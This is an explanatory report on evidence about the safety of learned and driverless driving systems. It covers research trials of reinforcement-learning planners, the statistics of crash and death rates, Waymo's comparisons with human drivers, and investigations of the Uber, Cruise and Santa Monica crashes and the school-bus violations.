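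Other results in the same paper are more worrying. When checked against CARLA's exact map, the areas the camera software marked as pedestrians overlapped with the true ones by less than 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed images recorded at the stop sign through the DriveVLM-RL policy, which could request up to 35 km/h. It requested 32.4 km/h on average when the way was clear and 30.0 km/h when the software detected a hazard. They caution that replaying single images only approximates real driving, and the van did stop in most of its runs. Still, a request for 30 km/h with a pedestrian ahead suggests the cap mattered a great deal. On the injury curve Ramesh and colleagues use, reducing an impact from 35 to 15 km/h lowers a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from 41 to 12 per cent, however badly the policy drives.

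The van's success rates were much higher than in simulation, because the real situations were simpler. On longer CARLA routes with traffic lights, the adapted DriveVLM-RL policy completed eight of 30 drives and collided in nine. In simulated towns it hadn't trained in, it completed at most 10 per cent of drives.

### Learned driving on public roads

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the driverless-car developer Motional, report much longer drives in *TreeIRL*. They tested four planners in Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars in dense Las Vegas traffic. The planners mainly controlled speed along a given path. A safety driver sat ready to take over, and a test engineer monitored the system.

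The best planner, TreeIRL, searches possible sequences of acceleration and braking, keeps 100 promising ones and picks the most human-like. It learned to choose by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from people's behaviour instead of training a policy on a given reward. Its predecessor, DriveIRL, uses the same kind of scoring but chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres.

| Planner | Front collisions per 100 simulated runs | Distance on the road | Distance per safety takeover |
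|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 4 | 186 km | 12.4 km |
| DriveIRL | 5 | 103 km | 2.3 km |
| DriveIRL with a safety filter | 3 | 141 km | 10.9 km |
| TreeIRL | 3 | 432 km | 28.8 km |

The safety filter increased DriveIRL's distance between takeovers almost fivefold, but it also made the car brake harshly more often. The simulated collision rates poorly predicted how much the planners would differ on the road. Tomov and colleagues reran the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision, which explains part of the gap between the simulated and road results.

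The TreeIRL team also trained policies by reinforcement learning, but none of these drove on the road. Using one such policy throughout the search took 912 milliseconds per decision, while the car needed a decision within 100 milliseconds. The policy was also too cautious, because it received data only on the vehicle directly ahead. The team's version of Gigaflow left the drivable area in 11 per cent of simulated scenes, compared with 1 per cent for TreeIRL. They had to rebuild Gigaflow without its original code, so this result may be due more to their copy than to the method.

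The largest fleet to use reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic had a much narrower task. In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars on a motorway near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers among those tested, which set only the cars' speed. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers of this kind in a one-lane simulation that replayed traffic recorded on the same motorway.

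*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a five-day trial of learned speed control in morning rush-hour traffic. More than 150 trained drivers took part, and the cars had level 2 automation, which requires the driver to supervise constantly. The trial shows that learned speed control can run in dense traffic under supervision, but it provides little evidence about how a policy behaves when a pedestrian steps into the road.

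Engineers can test riskier driving on closed ground. Selim and colleagues ran their policy in a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed another vehicle and dealt with one that overtook it. They call the results qualitative evidence. *Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning* (Song, 2026) moved a policy from simulation to a full-size off-road vehicle without retraining. Engineers can also keep a real car and a real pedestrian in separate test areas and show each a virtual version of the other, so nobody is hurt if the car fails to brake.

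### What companies have disclosed

Companies often publish research on systems that differ from the ones they sell or operate. Motional's planner was an experiment, and *RAD*, which involved the Chinese supplier Horizon Robotics, is a research method. In 2021, Waymo's researchers described its software as a system of separate modules, not a policy trained purely by reinforcement learning.

In the technical report *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's team writes that it uses the self-play configuration for "real-world deployment". Self-play made little difference on the nuPlan benchmark, which the team attributes to the benchmark's rule-based traffic. The report does not establish that every Xiaomi car runs this software.

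The report's main safety comparison also needs care because the overall score counts progress as well as safety. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, the larger version of the student scored 95.3 out of 100, ahead of the human driver's 94.8, because it made more progress (92.5 compared with 87.5). The human did better at avoiding collisions (100 compared with 99.2), staying on the road and keeping a safe time-to-collision.

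PlusAI says its SuperDrive product for lorries combines data from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving with self-play, which the company makes harder by, for example, having 60 per cent of the simulated drivers change lanes at once. The planner proposes several trajectories, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them against basic limits, such as avoiding collisions, before the lorry follows one. The company says a learning system is not a safety case on its own.

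It also says SuperDrive's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash or intervention rate to support this. When a driving mistake causes a lorry to crash, almost all the harm is to people outside the lorry. If a 36-tonne lorry hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by 48 km/h and the lorry's by 2 km/h.

Some customers already use learned driving software as driver assistance. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes openpilot, open-source software that steers many production cars while the driver supervises. Its developers compared policies that had practised recovering from their own errors in simulation with one trained only on recorded drives. The policy trained only on recordings matched human paths most closely but failed once its own steering determined what happened next. The developers also collected usage data on the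 policies from 500 users over about two months. That is more users than in most research trials, but usage data measure how much people rely on the system, not how often it would have crashed without a supervising driver.

### What a few hundred kilometres can measure

TreeIRL had no collisions in its 432 km of driving, but Tomov and colleagues point out that this count will always be zero because the safety driver takes over first. Even if the car had driven that distance without a safety driver and killed nobody, its true rate could be as high as one death every 144 km, about a million times the US average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no deadlier than average would take about 440 million km of driving without a death.

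A trial the size of TreeIRL's can show that a planner still needs its safety driver, because takeovers are frequent enough to count. TreeIRL had a takeover every 28.8 km, while US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Without its safety driver, TreeIRL would match that rate only if at most one in about 29,000 takeovers had prevented such a crash. That seems very unlikely, even if most of the takeovers were unnecessary.

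It is harder to tell from takeover counts who was in danger. TreeIRL's distance per takeover implies 15 takeovers. Four prevented traffic-light violations, and none were for cut-ins or failing to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The other 11 don't fit any of the published categories, and the count doesn't show how severe a collision would have been. Rerunning each takeover in simulation without the safety driver would give an estimated impact speed and show who would have been hit, though the results would depend on how the simulated road users react.

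## Crash records and investigations of driverless fleets

Commercial fleets drive much further than research trials. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At that rate, they cover the 432 km driven in the TreeIRL trial every minute or two. That is enough driving to compare injury rates with those in human-driven traffic, but barely enough to compare death rates.

### Miles without a death

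If deaths happen at random at an average rate of *F* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $e^{-Fn}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher than *F*, a company has to drive until that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives calculations of how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. A fleet needs 275 million miles without a death at the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. It needs 272 million miles at NHTSA's 2025 rate of 1.10, and 303 million at the rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

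A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. Estimating a death rate near the US average to within 20 per cent would take much more driving, about 8.7 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. But the formula applies only if nobody has died, and by then two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Each death increases the distance needed to show a rate no higher than 1.10:

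| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

This test is too strict for a single fleet, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides figures for a fairer comparison. In the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

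At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The record suggests a lower rate than that of human drivers, but falls just short of the usual 95 per cent standard. The human rate also isn't adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short.

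### Injuries and airbags as stand-ins for deaths

Researchers usually compare outcomes that are more frequent than fatal crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, and 1.61 that set off an airbag, per million miles. A fleet would need to drive only about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is no higher than the human rate, or about 2 million miles without an airbag crash.

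Using these outcomes to judge fatal risk assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with them. One physical reason to expect this is that a larger delta-v makes both airbag deployment and death more likely. Deaths might even fall further than injuries. Waymo points out that its software doesn't speed, drink or get distracted, and these are among the leading causes of fatal crashes.

Driverless cars can have their own rare and unusually deadly failures. Suppose a fleet has one-tenth as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers, but each crash is ten times as likely to kill because the software sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian and never brakes. The fleet would kill people at the same rate as human drivers, even though its serious-injury record would look excellent.

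### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
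| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, which is still large. If the three include both fatal crashes, as Waymo's definition requires, Waymo had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human estimate but only about two thirds fewer fatal ones. Two fatal crashes are too few to establish that the reductions differ, but they are a reason not to apply the 95 per cent figure to deaths.

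The improvement also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent, while front-to-rear injury crashes, which account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, fell by 48 per cent. A careful policy can do much less to prevent being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car ahead.

Waymo compares its crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file, with human drivers' crashes in police records from the same counties. It leaves motorway crashes out of the human data and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers led by Waymo's researchers, and anyone can download the data.

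Some of the choices in the comparison favour Waymo. The human injury-crash figures are adjusted upwards on the assumption that 32 per cent of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human figures for serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes are not corrected in this way, which works against Waymo.

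*Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026), an article in a German trade publication, argues that well-mapped areas, predictable traffic and low speeds make driverless fleets' crash statistics look better. Waymo partly corrects for this by weighting the comparison by location, but the mileage data don't allow it to adjust for the time of day. Hawkins, in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Delays to emergency vehicles, for instance, could lead to a death without appearing in a crash count.

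The comparison also excludes crashes that a Waymo car helps to cause without touching anyone. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how an SUV driver, trying to get round it, collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Apparently neither vehicle touched the Waymo car, so the comparison would exclude this crash even if it had killed the people in the truck. The human figures also leave out indirect causes, but people probably stop on motorways by mistake less often.

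### Independent checks and other fleets

Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that 22 per cent possibly met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

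That is almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent, but the underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77. Their rate for Waymo's cars is also lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.67, because they left out minor complaints. The percentages are close because both of their rates are lower than Waymo's by a similar factor.

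The choice of human benchmark matters more for people outside cars. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes over 271.3 million miles with two estimates for human drivers. The second estimate is calculated from police-reported rates in Teoh and colleagues' paper.

| Injury crashes with | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, by Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, at the rates in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
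| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 14 |

With the lower estimates, the reduction would be 69 per cent instead of 93 for pedestrians, and about 34 per cent instead of 86 for cyclists. The lower estimates are probably too low, because they average over whole urban areas, while Waymo does much of its driving in dense parts of San Francisco where more people walk and cycle. They are also not adjusted for unreported crashes. The benefit for pedestrians appears large with either set of estimates, but the size of the benefit for cyclists is quite uncertain. The IIHS study included only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes involving Waymo vehicles, too few to show a difference.

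Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those with occupied cars. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 per cent instead of 81, so empty cars explain a small part of the result.

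Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in 12 more, someone hit a stationary Waymo car from another direction. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was mostly because they were too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place. However, the descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, and a better driving policy might have avoided some crashes that other drivers caused.

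Other US fleets have no comparable crash rate because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS researchers counted 50 possibly police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including crashes during supervised driving, but these counts don't show which fleet is safer without the distances driven. In driverless crashes, they judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo's.

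### Deaths in crashes involving driverless cars

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles up to late August 2026. The table also includes the 2018 crash of an Uber test car, which had a safety driver.

| Date and place | Who died | Role of the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Tempe, Arizona | A pedestrian | An Uber test car hit her |
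| January 2025, San Francisco | One person in a six-car crash | A Waymo car was standing at a red light when another car hit it from behind at high speed |
| September 2025, Tempe | A motorcyclist | A Waymo car was slowing to turn and giving way to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear corner |
| August 2026, Dallas | A man hit by a human-driven car | The impact threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane |

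The details of the San Francisco crash come from a summary on SegmentFault. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* calls it the first fatal crash involving an automated car with nobody inside. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of the Tempe crash, in which the motorcyclist fell into the road and a car in the next lane followed immediately behind. The Dallas account comes from police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

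In all three Waymo cases, a human driver or rider caused the first impact. Under nuPlan's rules, neither the San Francisco nor the Tempe crash would count as the automated car's fault. But a count of fatal crashes involving automated cars gives both the same weight as a crash in which the automated car runs someone over.

The list of deaths involving driverless cars may grow. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a speeding truck hit a stopped Waymo car in November 2026, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries. Deaths involving driver-assistance systems belong in a separate category. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) describes the death of a 71-year-old pedestrian in October 2026. The Tesla was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, which requires a driver who watches the road and can take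 over.

### Uber, 2018: perception, braking and supervision

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). She was then about 110 metres away, and an emergency stop would have taken roughly 28 metres.

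The software failed first in perception. It classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The second failure was in the driving decisions. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed any emergency response for one second, a pause Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms. After that, the car was designed to brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and sound an alarm. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

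Full braking from the moment the software detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to around 16 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. This would have lowered the risk of serious injury from 86 to 25 per cent on the injury curve that Ramesh and colleagues use. Uber's rule had the same weakness as a fixed collision penalty.

The NTSB nevertheless named poor supervision as the probable cause. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had done too little to monitor its drivers or keep them attentive. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the later Cruise crash were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

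### Cruise, 2023: what the car did after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 mph.

In its recall filing with NHTSA the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over to clear the lane. The worst failure therefore came after the impact and began with a perception error, because the car no longer detected the person underneath it. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars.

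Supervision also failed because Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the crash left out the dragging, and regulators who rely on a company's reports can't correct a fault they aren't told about. In a 2024 settlement, Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Training in a simulator that removes vehicles at first contact, as PufferDrive does, can't prevent this kind of failure, because the policy never experiences the seconds after contact in which staying still is the only safe action.

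### Santa Monica, 2026: braking hard but perhaps driving too fast

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that, according to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Federal regulators described her injuries as minor, while the police called it a non-injury collision.

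Waymo added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. On the same injury curve as before, the risk of serious injury is 20 per cent at 14 mph and 8 per cent at 6 mph. If the account is correct, neither perception nor braking failed.

But the model compares drivers "in this same situation", which includes the approach speed. A careful person might have driven more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. With constant braking over the same distance, the speed from which a car could just have stopped is

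$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

So if the child had followed the same path, a car approaching about 1 mph more slowly could have avoided the collision. The possible failure is in the driving decisions made several seconds before the child appeared.

NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at busy times, whether they keep to the speed limit, and what the car did after the impact. Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child stood up and walked to the pavement, and that the car stayed where it was before moving to the side of the road. The car in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, so doing this safely depends on knowing where the injured person is. The NTSB has also opened an investigation.

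### School buses: violations without a collision

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Officials in Austin recorded 19 violations that school year. In one, described in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

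Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. But the Austin school district said in a letter that five violations had occurred in November after software updates, as Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 violations in total. The NTSB opened an investigation that month.

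On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA's filing says that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

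The later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether the update reduced it. Most incidents could have happened after the update because that period was longer or the fleet was larger, even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. NHTSA would need the number of encounters before and after the update to tell. Waymo mentions thousands a week nationwide but gives no exact figure.

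The recall describes cars that passed buses "after initially slowing or stopping", which suggests a faulty decision to proceed. For the Atlanta case, however, ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle. That would be a limit of perception, although a car that can see a stopped school bus could be programmed to wait until it knows the bus isn't loading. NHTSA's query is meant to find what caused the incidents that occurred after the update.

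Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so none appears in the injury comparison. A policy trained only to avoid collisions would lose no reward for passing a bus this way, even moments before a child stepped out.

### What the records can't attribute to reinforcement learning

Waymo's safety comparison covers the whole service, including the sensors, maps, choice of streets, speed limits, rules written by engineers and staff who help the cars remotely. It does not mention reinforcement learning. Any part of the service could account for an 82 per cent fall in injury crashes. A fleet's crash record is therefore not evidence of whether a reward function is sound or whether reinforcement learning failed in a fatal crash.

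Investigations are more informative than crash records because they examine the system itself, but none of the official findings so far traces a decision to a reward. Uber's failures involved object labels, a rule that delayed braking and an inattentive driver, and Cruise's involved a misread impact and a rule for pulling over. Even if a learned policy had made the decision to pass a school bus, an investigator would have to separate its contribution from those of the perception software before it and any safety filter after it.

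Waymo also combines all its software versions in one record, because smaller groups of miles give less certain results. This makes it hard to compare a fleet before and after a change in training. At Waymo's current rate of 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, a company would need to drive about 160 million miles with each of two versions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one has half the other's rate. Detecting the same difference in deaths would take billions of miles.

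Companies could learn more by running controlled comparisons, as Huang and colleagues did with two differently trained policies in the same van. Outside researchers would need better crash data. Teoh and colleagues ask regulators to require mileage by month, location and type of operation, and to limit how much companies can black out in crash reports. To study reinforcement learning, researchers would also need to know which software version was driving and how the company had trained it.
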